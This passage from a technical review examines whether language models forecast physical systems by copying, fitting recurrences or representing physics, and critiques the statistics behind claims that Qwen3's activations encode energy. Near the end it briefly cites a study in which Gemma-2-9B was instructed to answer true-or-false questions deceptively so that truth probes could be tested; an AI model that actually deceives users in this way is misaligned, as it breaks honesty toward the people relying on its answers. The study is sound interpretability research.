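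The first of these trends is less informative than it looks, because a forecaster that just repeated the last state would also have an error that falls as one over the number of steps. The simulation always covered the same span of time, so going from 2 steps to 40 makes each step twenty times shorter, and the final state then differs from the one before it by roughly a twentieth as much. Better evidence for the models is that, with enough steps in the prompt, the errors of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models were about ten times smaller than this baseline's.

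Bao and colleagues also compared ten-step and longer forecasts with a linear model fitted to the prompt, and the language models won clearly. But that linear model was a weak opponent. It predicted each of the 14 points from all 14 points of the previous state, so it had to fit 14 weights per point from only 30 transitions. A better generic rule would use only a point and its two neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. For heat flow, the rule is

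$$u_i(t+\Delta t) = u_i(t) + r\,\big[u_{i-1}(t) - 2u_i(t) + u_{i+1}(t)\big],$$

with one unknown number $r$, and 30 transitions contain 360 examples of it with both neighbours printed. Allen–Cahn needs an additional cubic term. Without this comparison, the results cannot show whether the models do anything beyond fitting a local rule.

The total heat in an insulated rod stays constant. In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts kept it closer to constant than conventional solvers did on the same coarse grid. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model picks up conservation principles from its context. However, a forecaster that only repeated the last state would conserve heat perfectly, and so would the neighbour rule above, apart from effects at the ends of the rod. The result therefore shows that the forecasts are good, but not that the model keeps track of total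 heat.

The three-stage account of in-context learning is based on the models' uncertainty, which Bao and colleagues measured by the entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, of the probabilities for the next number. The entropy is zero when the model is certain and large when many numbers are about equally likely.

- With 2 time steps, the models place commas with near certainty, but the numbers between them have little to do with the equation.
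- Between 2 and 10 steps, entropy peaks and accuracy improves quickly.
- From about 10 steps, entropy falls and accuracy improves more slowly.

This is a useful description of the output, but it doesn't identify a mechanism, because a lookup procedure could go through the same stages as it collected more cases to compare. Low entropy also doesn't indicate accuracy. In the ten-step forecasts, the entropy of the models' predictions fell while their errors grew.

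Additional training to follow instructions sometimes makes a model's forecasts worse. Gruver and colleagues found this with the chat versions of LLaMA-2, and Bao and colleagues found it with the two smaller Llama 3 models but not the largest.

### Context parroting

The first evidence that models forecast by copying from the prompt came from Chronos, a model that was not trained on text. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) gave Chronos 512 readings of one coordinate at a time from 135 chaotic systems. Its forecasts were accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Only one of the networks they trained separately on the same readings did as well. Chronos forecast better when the last 30 readings closely resembled an earlier stretch of the prompt, and Zhang and Gilpin found that it was repeating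 what had followed that stretch.

Zhang and Gilpin turned this behaviour into an algorithm called context parroting, which finds the earlier part of the prompt that most closely matches the latest readings and copies what followed it. The algorithm skips matches too near the end of the prompt, so that the latest readings cannot match themselves. It copies everything after the match, up to the end of the prompt, and repeats that block if the forecast has to go further.

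The algorithm, which has no trained weights, beat all six models in the comparison on the chaotic systems. Its forecasts stayed within the error limit for 2.2 Lyapunov times on average, against 1.7 for Chronos and 1.1 for Google's TimesFM. It also had the smallest average error over 50 steps on heartbeat recordings and on measurements from a network of 28 electronic circuits. It tied for first with a model called Moirai on 23 simulated coupled oscillators, the closest of these systems to masses on springs, and came third on turbulence.

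None of the six models was trained on text. Five were trained on time series from many fields and one, DynaMix, on chaotic systems. Chronos is the closest to a language model. Ansari and colleagues, who introduced it in *Chronos* (2024), used a language model's architecture and training procedure with little change except for converting numbers to tokens, but they trained it on about 100 billion readings. The extension to models like LLaMA-2 therefore depends on the analogy with induction heads. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues used parroting as a baseline.

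Parroting does explain how a scaling law can arise without any learning of rules. The states of a chaotic system settle onto a set called an attractor, which has a dimension $d$ that need not be a whole number. If $L$ past states are scattered over it, about $L\epsilon^d$ of them lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the present state. The nearest one is at the distance where this number is about 1, so

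$$\epsilon \propto L^{-1/d}.$$

The error of the copied forecast is proportional to this distance, so it falls as a power of the context length. Across the chaotic systems, the measured exponents followed $1/d$ closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Zhang and Gilpin suggest the same geometry may partly explain LLaMA-2's scaling law. This explanation would also fit the early plateau for random walks, which have no attractor to return to.

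Even Chronos does more than copy from its prompt. With short prompts it beat the parroting algorithm, apparently by continuing the local trend. Zhang and Gilpin also cut the prompt into pieces of $k$ readings and shuffled all but the last. When the prompt was long enough, Chronos forecast better from the shuffled version than from the last piece alone. Shuffling left no long stretch to copy, so the model must have used statistics of the earlier values and short sequences.

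Copying whole states from the prompt also fails to explain the results on partial differential equations. A cooling rod never returns to an earlier temperature profile, and solutions of the Allen–Cahn equation do not return to earlier states either, so the prompt contains no state that the model could copy to predict the next one correctly. The Llama models could still have copied individual values from places in the prompt where a point and its neighbours had similar values.

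### Does pretraining on text help?

Training on text might contribute little to forecasting if forecasting needs only generic operations. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) argued that it contributes almost nothing. They tested three forecasting systems built around GPT-2 or LLaMA, all of which pass the series through learned layers instead of a text prompt. They removed the language model, or replaced it with one attention layer or one small transformer block, and trained the resulting systems. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one simplified version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

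These counts compare each original model with the best of three replacements. If all four were equally good, the original would win 6 or 7 times out of 26 by chance, and OneFitsAll won 7. This indicates that the language model makes no difference to OneFitsAll's accuracy, not that it reduces it, which is still a weakness in a system whose selling point is the language model. Training Time-LLM on a weather dataset took 3,003 minutes with LLaMA and about 2 minutes without it.

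Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by giving CALF's language model random weights. Over 16 comparisons, random weights with further training came first 8 times, pretrained weights with further training 3 times, and frozen pretrained weights 5 times. Frozen random weights never came first. Pretrained and random weights therefore came first equally often overall, but pretrained weights were better when frozen. Shuffling the input also produced evidence against the language models. On one dataset of electrical transformer temperatures, it raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the error of the version without a language model by 56%.

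Qiu and colleagues replied in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) that training on one dataset at a time encourages overfitting and hides language models' ability to generalize to new kinds of data. They trained across many datasets and found benefits, though not in every setting. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), Roger, Legate and colleagues studied how quickly a model learns by training Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, on time series from either its pretrained weights or random ones. The model with random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. It eventually became competitive, so pretraining mainly sped up learning rather than giving the model a skill it could not learn from the data.

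These results can all be true. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy after training on each dataset, when the advantage of earlier training on text has mostly disappeared. The other studies tested how well models transfer to new data or how fast they learn, where that advantage should matter most.

An experiment by Roger and colleagues examines what gives language models a head start in forecasting before they are trained on numbers. They ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the frozen Qwen3-0.6B and fitted a single weighted sum that turns the activations at each token into one number, so each passage became a series of 512 numbers. They chose the sum's weights to make each series resemble some real series in a bank of 10,000, without specifying which one in advance. The closest matches included 686 different real series. That number fell to 54 when the model's weights were random and to 4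 when the input tokens were random.

*Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining*, a shorter paper from 2026, describes the same kind of readout and concludes that the model has usable forecasting structure before any exposure to time series. Its results support a weaker claim. The bank's series have a variance of 1, so a flat line would have a mean squared error of 1, and the readout's error averaged 0.72 on new passages. When used to forecast, the readout was better than repeating the last value in only 37% of cases, although its average error was 16% lower. Because the input was prose, the experiment shows that activations drift and jump along a text somewhat as real series do over time, but it doesn't show what Qwen3 computes when given displacements.

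A second short paper, *Feature Geometry of Language Models Transfer Across Modalities to Time Series*, reports that switching off one attention head and the feed-forward network in layer 1 of Qwen3-0.6B worsened forecasts mainly for periodic series and text prediction mainly for repetitive passages. Roger and colleagues call their evidence for this circuit preliminary. If it holds up, at least part of what carries over from language is the handling of repetition, as a copying account would predict.

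### Error patterns that could separate the mechanisms

Longer prompts help whether a model forecasts by copying earlier readings, fitting a recurrence or simulating the physics, since a simulation could also use the extra readings to estimate velocity and stiffness. Accuracy that rises with context length is therefore no evidence for one of these mechanisms over another. Song and colleagues also observed this rise when Qwen3 forecast springs.

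The steepness of the rise also doesn't reliably distinguish copying from averaging out random rounding errors. For a system with two vibration frequencies and no drift, the attractor has dimension 2, so the error of copying falls in the long run as $1/\sqrt L$. Averaging out rounding errors typically gives the same rate.

The size of the errors better distinguishes copying from fitting a recurrence. A mass with $\omega = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, swinging between −1.000 and 1.000, has a period of 62.83 steps. A copying algorithm has nothing useful to copy until the prompt is longer than that. Its best match is then 63 steps back, so the copy lags by 0.017 radian and produces errors of up to 0.017. The error drops below 0.001 only when the algorithm can copy from 377 steps back, which is close to six full periods (376.99 steps). A recurrence fitted to the first 17 readings already predicts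 the next value that accurately. In long forecasts, the copying algorithm's lag jumps by another 0.017 radian when the copied block runs out and the algorithm repeats it, whereas an error in a fitted frequency makes the forecast drift away smoothly.

Tests with a change partway through the prompt would further distinguish the mechanisms. In the first two tests below, the prompt includes a few readings from after the change.

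| Change | Copying | Fitted linear recurrence | Physical computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes the mass on the spring, and its swing doubles | Falls back to the old, smaller swing | Correct | Correct |
| Someone pushes a pendulum, and its swing grows from 0.2 to 1.5 radians | Falls back to the old, smaller swing | Right size, but too fast | Correct |
| The prompt states in words that a spring four times as stiff replaces the old one from the next step | Old frequency | Old frequency | Frequency doubles |

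The pendulum is a useful test because its period depends on how far it swings. The period is about 16% longer at an amplitude of 1.5 radians than at 0.2, and a linear recurrence fitted to the small swings cannot predict this. The angles would have to be given in radians, since rescaling would hide the size of the swing. Zhang and Gilpin recommend similar tests, such as asking a model to infer an unmeasured parameter or to forecast a regime that its context doesn't include.

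Real mechanisms may be less distinct than the columns of the table. A model that looks up earlier first differences and adds them to the latest value could forecast a drifting mass's movement to positions absent from the earlier data, which plain copying cannot do. Zhang and Gilpin also describe Farmer and Sidorowich's older method, which finds several close matches and fits a small linear model to what followed them. For an ideal spring, that linear model is the same as the recurrence for the spring's position.

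## Correlations between Qwen3's activations and energy

Because forecast errors alone don't show how a model arrives at its numbers, Song and colleagues searched Qwen3's activations while it continued the motion of masses on springs. They found many that correlate with energy, and conclude that the model forms physical concepts from the prompt, although it wasn't trained specifically on physics. They reach this conclusion in both the August 2025 version of the study and the 2026 revision, using different models, prompts and measurements in each.

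### The August 2025 version

The first version used a Qwen3 model with 64 layers and 5,120 coordinates in each activation vector. Besides the chain of three masses and two springs, it covered three pendulums hanging side by side, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Gravity adds a term to the pendulums' energy:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big(\tfrac12 m_i v_i^2 + m_i g z_i\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\tfrac12 k_i\,(l_i - d_i)^2,$$

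where $z_i$ is the height of mass $i$ and $d_i$ is the present length of spring $i$.

The total energy depends on all three masses, but each prompt contained the history of only one coordinate, so no single prompt contained enough information to calculate it.

Song and colleagues trained 85 sparse autoencoders, each on the activations from one layer at one context length. Each autoencoder rebuilt an activation vector $x$ as $\hat x$ from 10,240 features $c$, none of them negative. Training minimised the average reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features:

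$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 + 0.001\,\lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

Song and colleagues then correlated every feature with total, kinetic and potential energy and examined the 100 highest correlations. In both systems, the correlations with total energy were weak in the lowest layers, rose sharply towards the middle layers, and then levelled off or fell slightly. They exceeded a random baseline in every layer and grew gradually with context length.

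Song and colleagues tested whether features might match the total energy by numerical coincidence. They reasoned that a feature that truly encodes energy should also track energy's components. For each of the 1% of features that correlated best with total energy, they took its correlation with total energy and its correlation with kinetic energy. The correlation between these two values across the features is what they call the synchronization strength. They computed it for potential energy in the same way. For the springs, both synchronization strengths were far above the random baseline, even with short prompts.

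Features that have nothing to do with energy could also pass this check by chance if they keep a fairly steady value throughout each trajectory. Such a feature can match only a trajectory's average kinetic energy. Over a full swing, a vibration divides its energy about equally between kinetic and potential, so systems with more total energy also have more kinetic energy on average. A feature that matches total energy by luck will therefore tend to match kinetic energy too. If average kinetic energy and total energy had a correlation of 0.95 across trajectories, the meaningless features in the top 1% would have a synchronization strength of about 0.67, by this reference's calculation. The random baseline would still be near zero, because a random number has no such connection with energy. Song and colleagues report values above 0.5 for contexts of 256 steps and more, and features of this kind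 could produce values that high.

The result for the pendulums is harder to dismiss. Their potential energy is much larger than their kinetic energy, so their total energy is almost the same as the potential. Synchronization with kinetic energy was no better than the baseline for short prompts, but it rose sharply as the prompts grew. The relation between the energies doesn't depend on prompt length, so the activations must have changed. The change could still be simple, such as activations varying less from step to step when the prompt is longer.

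### The 2026 revision

Song and colleagues retitled the revised paper *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* and rebuilt the experiment around Qwen3-14B and the three masses on springs. The prompt now contains all three positions, and the model generates only the third while it continues to receive the true values of the first two. Each forecast covers 32 steps after a context of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 steps.

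The revision mainly studies the raw residual stream and leaves the sparse autoencoders to the supplement. Autoencoders reconstruct activation vectors imperfectly, and Song and colleagues worried that small errors could change the digits the model prints. They also suggest that single coordinates may already separate physical quantities fairly well.

To score forecasts, they combine two errors. With $\hat x_t$ for the forecast, $x_t$ for the true displacement, and $\Delta x_t$ for the first difference, these are

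$$\mathrm{NRMSE}_x = \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac1T\sum_t(\hat x_t - x_t)^2}}{\sigma(x)+\epsilon},\qquad
\mathrm{NRMSE}_{\Delta x} = \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac1{T-1}\sum_t(\Delta\hat x_t - \Delta x_t)^2}}{\sigma(\Delta x)+\epsilon},$$

and the combined score is

$$r = \sqrt{\mathrm{NRMSE}_x^2 + \mathrm{NRMSE}_{\Delta x}^2}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The velocity error penalizes forecasts that stay near the average position and ignore the vibration. A flat forecast at the average has a displacement error of 1 and a velocity error of at least 1, so its combined score is at least 1.41. A forecast with exactly the right motion but one standard deviation too high scores 1.

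Both errors fell as the context grew. The model often produced only a coarse oscillation with short prompts, but followed the timing and size of the swings more closely with long ones. Some forecasts failed drastically. From 500 trajectories, Song and colleagues chose 20 valid forecasts and 20 failed ones, and used the failures as a control group.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at 11 of the model's 40 layers, at the vertical bar before the third displacement. They computed the absolute value of the correlation between each coordinate and each physical quantity, pooling all trajectories and time steps in a group. The quantities were the Lagrangian, the total, kinetic and potential energy, and the displacement and velocity of the third mass and their squares. Twenty trajectories of 32 steps give 640 pairs of numbers for each correlation. For each layer, the paper reports the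 30 highest correlations out of 5,120.

The pattern across layers resembled the one in August. Correlations with the Lagrangian were fairly weak in the early layers, grew towards the middle, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Correlations were higher with longer contexts and, among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in larger models. Chains of four masses gave weaker correlations than chains of three. Activations in Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Ministral 3 also correlated with energy, but the correlations were distributed differently across their layers.

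Qwen3's activations correlated more strongly with the energies in valid forecasts than in failed ones. The displacement of the third mass was an exception, with stronger correlations in failed forecasts. Song and colleagues take the first result as a sign that successful forecasting is associated with a representation of energy, but they caution that most of the failed forecasts had collapsed to a nearly constant output.

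### The largest correlation expected by chance

Someone who searches thousands of coordinates for the best match to anything will find a good match. Statisticians have studied how good that match will be. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) discusses genetic data from 90 people with 47,292 measurements each. A standard procedure picked 25 of the measurements, and a weighted sum of these had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of the gene under study. That correlation should be compared with the best fit that the same search would find for pure noise.

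The evidence for a correlation between Qwen3's activations and energy depends heavily on how many data points are independent. Total energy is constant along a frictionless trajectory, so the 640 pairs contain only 20 different energies, each repeated 32 times, and are not 640 independent samples.

The following calculation is this reference's own. If two normally distributed variables are unrelated and there are $n$ independent points, the quantity

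$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

follows Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. Among 5,120 unrelated coordinates, the largest correlation should be close to the value that chance exceeds once in 5,120 tries. The thirtieth should be close to the value that chance exceeds 30 times in 5,120.

| Independent points | Largest by chance | Thirtieth by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one energy for each trajectory) | 0.74 | 0.59 |
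| 500 (one energy for each trajectory, all 500 used) | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 640 (every step counted as independent) | 0.15 | 0.11 |

An activation with no information about energy could therefore correlate with energy at 0.7 in a sample this size. If Song and colleagues had run the same analysis on all 500 trajectories, correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 would have been well above chance.

Fan and colleagues prove that, for large samples, $n$ times the largest squared correlation behaves approximately like the largest of 5,120 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 points, this approximation gives a largest correlation of 0.83, which is too high, so the table uses the t distribution instead.

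The first row of the table rests on two assumptions, and real activations will satisfy neither exactly. One is that each activation is steady within a trajectory. If it also fluctuates from step to step, the fluctuations have no correlation with a constant energy and dilute the match. Let $\bar h$ be the average of an activation over a trajectory, and let $s$ be the share of the activation's variance that comes from differences between trajectories. Then

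$$\rho(h,E) = \rho(\bar h,E)\,\sqrt{s}.$$

If half of the variance is between trajectories, the chance figures fall from 0.74 and 0.59 to 0.52 and 0.42. If only a fifth is, they fall to 0.33 and 0.26, still more than twice the figures for 640 independent points.

The calculation also assumes that the 5,120 coordinates are independent. In a real model many of them are correlated, so the search makes fewer separate attempts and the largest chance correlation is modestly lower. A search through just 100 independent patterns would still find a largest correlation of about 0.56 with 20 points. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, gave half of them mutual correlations of 0.8, and found that the distribution of the largest chance correlation did not change very much. The thirtieth-largest correlation behaves a little differently. On average, 30 coordinates would still exceed 0.59, but the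 number would vary more between samples, with few in most and a great many in some.

These figures give the level that the correlations with total energy would have to exceed to be distinguished from chance. That level is several times higher than the number of data pairs suggests, though this doesn't prove that the correlations are accidental. They are also doubtful because, as shown earlier, the rescaled positions in the prompt don't determine the scale of the energy. A very high correlation across different systems would therefore be surprising even if the model were tracking everything in its prompt.

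### Why it matters how the random baseline was drawn

Song and colleagues plot the correlations with total energy next to those with a baseline $R$, which they describe as a random arbitrary value drawn at the same scale as $E$. They don't say whether they drew a new value of $R$ at every time step or one for each trajectory, and the comparison depends on this.

If $R$ takes a new random value at every step, it has 640 independent values, and its best correlations with the activations will be about 0.11 to 0.15. Total energy has only 20 independent values, so its best correlation could reach 0.6 or 0.7, and it would appear to beat the baseline easily, even if the activations contained nothing about energy. If $R$ instead takes one random value for each trajectory, repeated 32 times, it has the same structure as energy and the comparison is fair. A baseline close to 0.1 in the plot would suggest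 a new value at every step, and a baseline several times higher would suggest one value for each trajectory.

Neuroscientists have often made this mistake, and they call the results "nonsense correlations". The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 report by Guido Meijer that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Neural activity and prices both drift slowly, and two slowly drifting series often correlate even when they are unrelated. Standard significance tests treat each moment as an independent observation, so they greatly underestimate how likely such a correlation is to arise by chance.

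A more serious example concerns the striatum, a brain region where many studies had found neurons that seemed to encode the value of an action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons that encode action values by construction, and the standard test identified 42% of them. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had no connection with the task. The test also classified 42% of these as action-value neurons, although its nominal error rate was slightly under 10%. When they corrected for drift in real recordings from the basal ganglia, where earlier work had identified action-value neurons, they no longer detected any. They concluded that the published tests could not have shown that action-value neurons exist, which leaves open whether they do. Similarly, the correlations between Qwen3's activations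 and total energy cannot show that the model represents energy until someone tests them against a baseline that repeats within each trajectory.

### Trends that chance would also produce

The correlations grow with context length and model size, and peak in the middle layers. Chance might still explain these patterns, because how strong a correlation can arise by chance also differs across these conditions.

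Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 coordinates and Qwen3-14B has 5,120. With 20 independent points and steady activations, the thirtieth-highest chance correlation is about 0.49 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger, and the highest rises from 0.68 to 0.74. Some increase in the top correlations with model size is therefore expected by chance, because larger models have more coordinates to search.

Longer contexts may raise the correlation expected by chance in a different way. The prompt doubles in length during the forecast when the history has 32 steps, but grows by only 6% when it has 512. An activation that summarises the whole prompt, such as the average of its numbers or an estimate of the frequency, therefore changes less during the forecast when the history is long. More of its variance then lies between trajectories, which strengthens chance correlations with energy, since energy is constant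 within each trajectory.

The same argument applies to depth. At the bottom of the model, the vector for a vertical bar is the same in every prompt, because every bar is the same token. The vector becomes distinctive for a trajectory only after attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt, which happens over several layers. If the middle layers have the most distinctive and stable vectors, they will also have the highest correlations with random numbers that repeat within each trajectory.

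Running the same analysis with repeated random numbers would show whether these effects are large enough to account for the reported trends. The effects do not obviously explain why four masses gave weaker correlations than three.

### Valid and failed forecasts

Much of this criticism does not apply to the contrast between valid and failed forecasts. Both groups contain 20 trajectories and both searches cover the same 5,120 coordinates, so the correlations expected by chance should be similar unless the activations are much steadier in one group.

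The contrast is still weak evidence for total energy, because with 20 energies in each group the difference could be due to chance. Kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian change from step to step, so each trajectory provides more than one independent point, but fewer than 32, because the forecast lasts only 3.2 seconds and neighbouring steps are nearly the same. If each trajectory provided three independent points, chance alone would produce a largest correlation of about 0.46 and a thirtieth-largest of about 0.35. The energies are also algebraically related, so their separate curves are not independent confirmations.

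The result for displacement was reversed, with activations correlating more strongly with $x_3$ in failed forecasts. This suggests that the model's internal state differed in kind between the two groups, because added noise alone would have lowered all the correlations.

The weaker correlations with energy in the failed forecasts could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, because the model's output becomes part of its input. After a collapse, the recent values of $x_3$ in the prompt form a nearly flat line, so the model has less motion to represent than in a valid forecast, where they continue to oscillate. The collapse may also account for the displacement result. If $x_3$ in this comparison means the model's own output, a collapsed forecast repeats almost the same value 32 times, and chance correlations rise as they do for total energy.

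A researcher could remove this difference in two ways. One is to supply the true $x_3$ after every step and still read the activations just before it, so that both groups have intact prompts. The other is to use only the first forecast step, before the model has added anything to the prompt, and test whether activations there correlate less with energy in trajectories whose forecasts later fail. The second test has only one data point per trajectory, so it would need most of the 500 trajectories.

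### Shuffled energies and control tasks

The most direct control for the chance correlations is to shuffle the 20 energies between the trajectories. The researcher keeps the activations as they are, gives each trajectory the energy of another, repeats the search for the 30 best coordinates, and does this many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability research needs proper statistical tests, gives the formula for the resulting p-value. With $K$ shuffles it is

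$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{K+1}.$$

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. A comparison with a single random baseline can't be interpreted as a p-value, because one draw doesn't show how much the result varies.

For quantities that change with time, such as kinetic energy, the shuffling needs a small modification. The researcher should exchange whole 32-step records between trajectories, because shuffling single values would destroy the energy's smooth course and again make the 640 points look independent. Neuroscientists do this with recording sessions. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* adds up the correlation between neural activity and behaviour over all sessions, and compares the sum with 1,000 versions in which the behaviour comes from a different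 session. The method doesn't assume that successive trials, or neurons in the same recording, are independent. When experimenters generate a variable at random, they can also redraw it by the same rules. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* does this for the side on which a stimulus appears. Since Song and colleagues simulate their systems, they could simulate new ones and use the energies of those systems as the baseline.

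In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a similar tool to test whether a probe finds parts of speech in a language model's activations or learns them by itself. They assigned each word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on random ones. On activations from ELMo, an early model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached a similar 97.3% on real parts of speech, but it memorised the random ones well enough to reach 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

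The control also changed which layer looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The middle-layer peak in Qwen3 needs to be checked against a control in the same way. A layer with a correlation of 0.7 for energy and 0.6 for repeated random numbers would be less informative than one with correlations of 0.5 and 0.2.

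Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a problem much like that of the repeated energies. Its probes predict success from a model's hidden states at different positions in a text, and a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the shuffled version by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

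*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the original design because a control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe can do best by pure memorisation. This objection has little force for total energy, which does have one value for each trajectory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the activations come from a random model, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. This dependence is useful for Qwen3, because shuffling the energies is meant to measure how easily these particular activations match any set of 20 numbers.

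### New trajectories and untrained models

Another control is to choose the coordinates on one set of trajectories and test them on another. If the 30 best coordinates from 20 trajectories ranked highly only by chance, their correlations will drop sharply on new data. On 100 new trajectories, a coordinate unrelated to energy would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.08. The test needs entirely new trajectories, because time steps held back from the original 20 would have the same energies.

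Held-out trajectories are even more necessary for a probe that combines coordinates, because a linear probe with 5,120 weights can almost always reproduce 20 energies perfectly, whatever their values.

Repeating the analysis on an untrained model would test whether the correlation depends on anything that Qwen3 learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of places it searched. The paper reports a similar problem with BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomly initialised copies.

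Probes sometimes do better on trained models than on random ones. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe could estimate a place's location from the vectors for the tokens in its name, before any layer had processed them, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38, while the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. This difference, which was much smaller than the full $R^2$, was the proper measure of what the model had learned.

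For the spring forecasts, the researcher would keep Qwen3's token vectors, replace the weights in its layers with random ones, and give it the same prompts. Random attention would produce something like an average of the digits in the prompt. This average would differ between trajectories and stay almost constant over each forecast, the conditions under which chance correlations with energy are largest. If the randomized network's activations correlated with energy as strongly as the trained model's, the trained model's correlations would be evidence only that different prompts produce different activations.

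### Removing simpler quantities

A correlation that passed all these tests would be real, but the activations might encode something other than energy, such as frequency. Frequency is related to energy whenever the systems come from limited ranges of masses and stiffnesses, and encoding it would help a model forecast. In recent research on in-context learning, a simpler explanation similarly replaced a more ambitious one. Park and colleagues gave language models random walks on a graph and found that the token representations rearranged to mirror the graph. Some took this as a sign that models flexibly reorganise their representations to solve the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* shows that circuits of induction heads fully explain how well the models do the task.

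For potential energy, the first quantity to rule out is squared displacement. Song and colleagues plot correlations with $x_3^2$ and $v_3^2$ alongside those with the energies, but comparing separate curves doesn't show how much the energies add. A partial correlation does. It measures how far an activation $h$ and the potential energy $V$ still vary together once a third quantity $Z$ has accounted for as much of both as it can:

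$$\rho(h,V\mid Z) = \frac{\rho(h,V) - \rho(h,Z)\,\rho(V,Z)}{\sqrt{\big(1-\rho(h,Z)^2\big)\big(1-\rho(V,Z)^2\big)}}.$$

Suppose an activation has a correlation of 0.60 with potential energy and 0.70 with a squared displacement, and the correlation between energy and the squared displacement is 0.85. The partial correlation between the activation and energy, controlling for the squared displacement, has a numerator of 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.005 and comes to about 0.01. The squared displacement therefore accounts for nearly all of the activation's correlation with energy.

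For the free chain, the researcher should remove the squared extensions of the two springs instead of $x_3^2$. In the potential energy, each squared extension is multiplied by half its spring's stiffness, which differs between systems. The variation in potential energy that remains after the removal therefore comes from the stiffnesses, and an activation that still correlated with it would be responding to more than the chain's shape.

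## Removing or weighting the energy-correlated activations

An activation can correlate strongly with energy and still have no effect on the forecast, because later layers may not use it. Song and colleagues tried to rule this out in both versions of their study. In August 2025 they removed the features that correlated best with energy and measured how much worse the forecasts became. In the 2026 revision they left the model intact and used gradients to estimate how much each activation contributes to the digits the model outputs.

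### Setting features to zero

In the 2025 experiment, Song and colleagues picked the four layers where autoencoder features had the highest average correlation with total energy. They set the 1% of features with the highest correlation (about 100 of 10,240) to zero and passed the modified activations to the next layer. The prompts had 256, 512 or 1,024 past steps, and the forecasts covered 16 steps.

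They scored a forecast $\hat z$ against the true values $z$ with a relative error that runs from 0 to 1, and the effect of the removal by how much this error grew:

$$\mathrm{Err} = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z\rVert}{\lVert \hat z\rVert + \lVert z\rVert}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{removed}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{intact}}}{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that the error doubled. For the springs, forecasts got worse at all three prompt lengths. For the pendulums, they worsened more with longer prompts, where the features also seemed to track kinetic energy better. Song and colleagues conclude that the model needs these features to forecast successfully.

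The pendulum trend may come from measuring the damage with $\varepsilon$, which divides by the intact model's error, because that error falls as the prompt grows. If the removal adds 0.05 to the error at every prompt length, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 when the intact error is 0.10 and 2.5 when it is 0.02. Absolute errors would show whether longer prompts make the features more important.

### The missing comparisons

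Song and colleagues do not report removing an equal number of other features for comparison. Their result therefore shows that the model forecasts worse without these features, which number about 100, but not that their correlation with energy matters.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B, a Google model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked autoencoder features by alignment with a probe for truth and, separately, by the gradient of the model's answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

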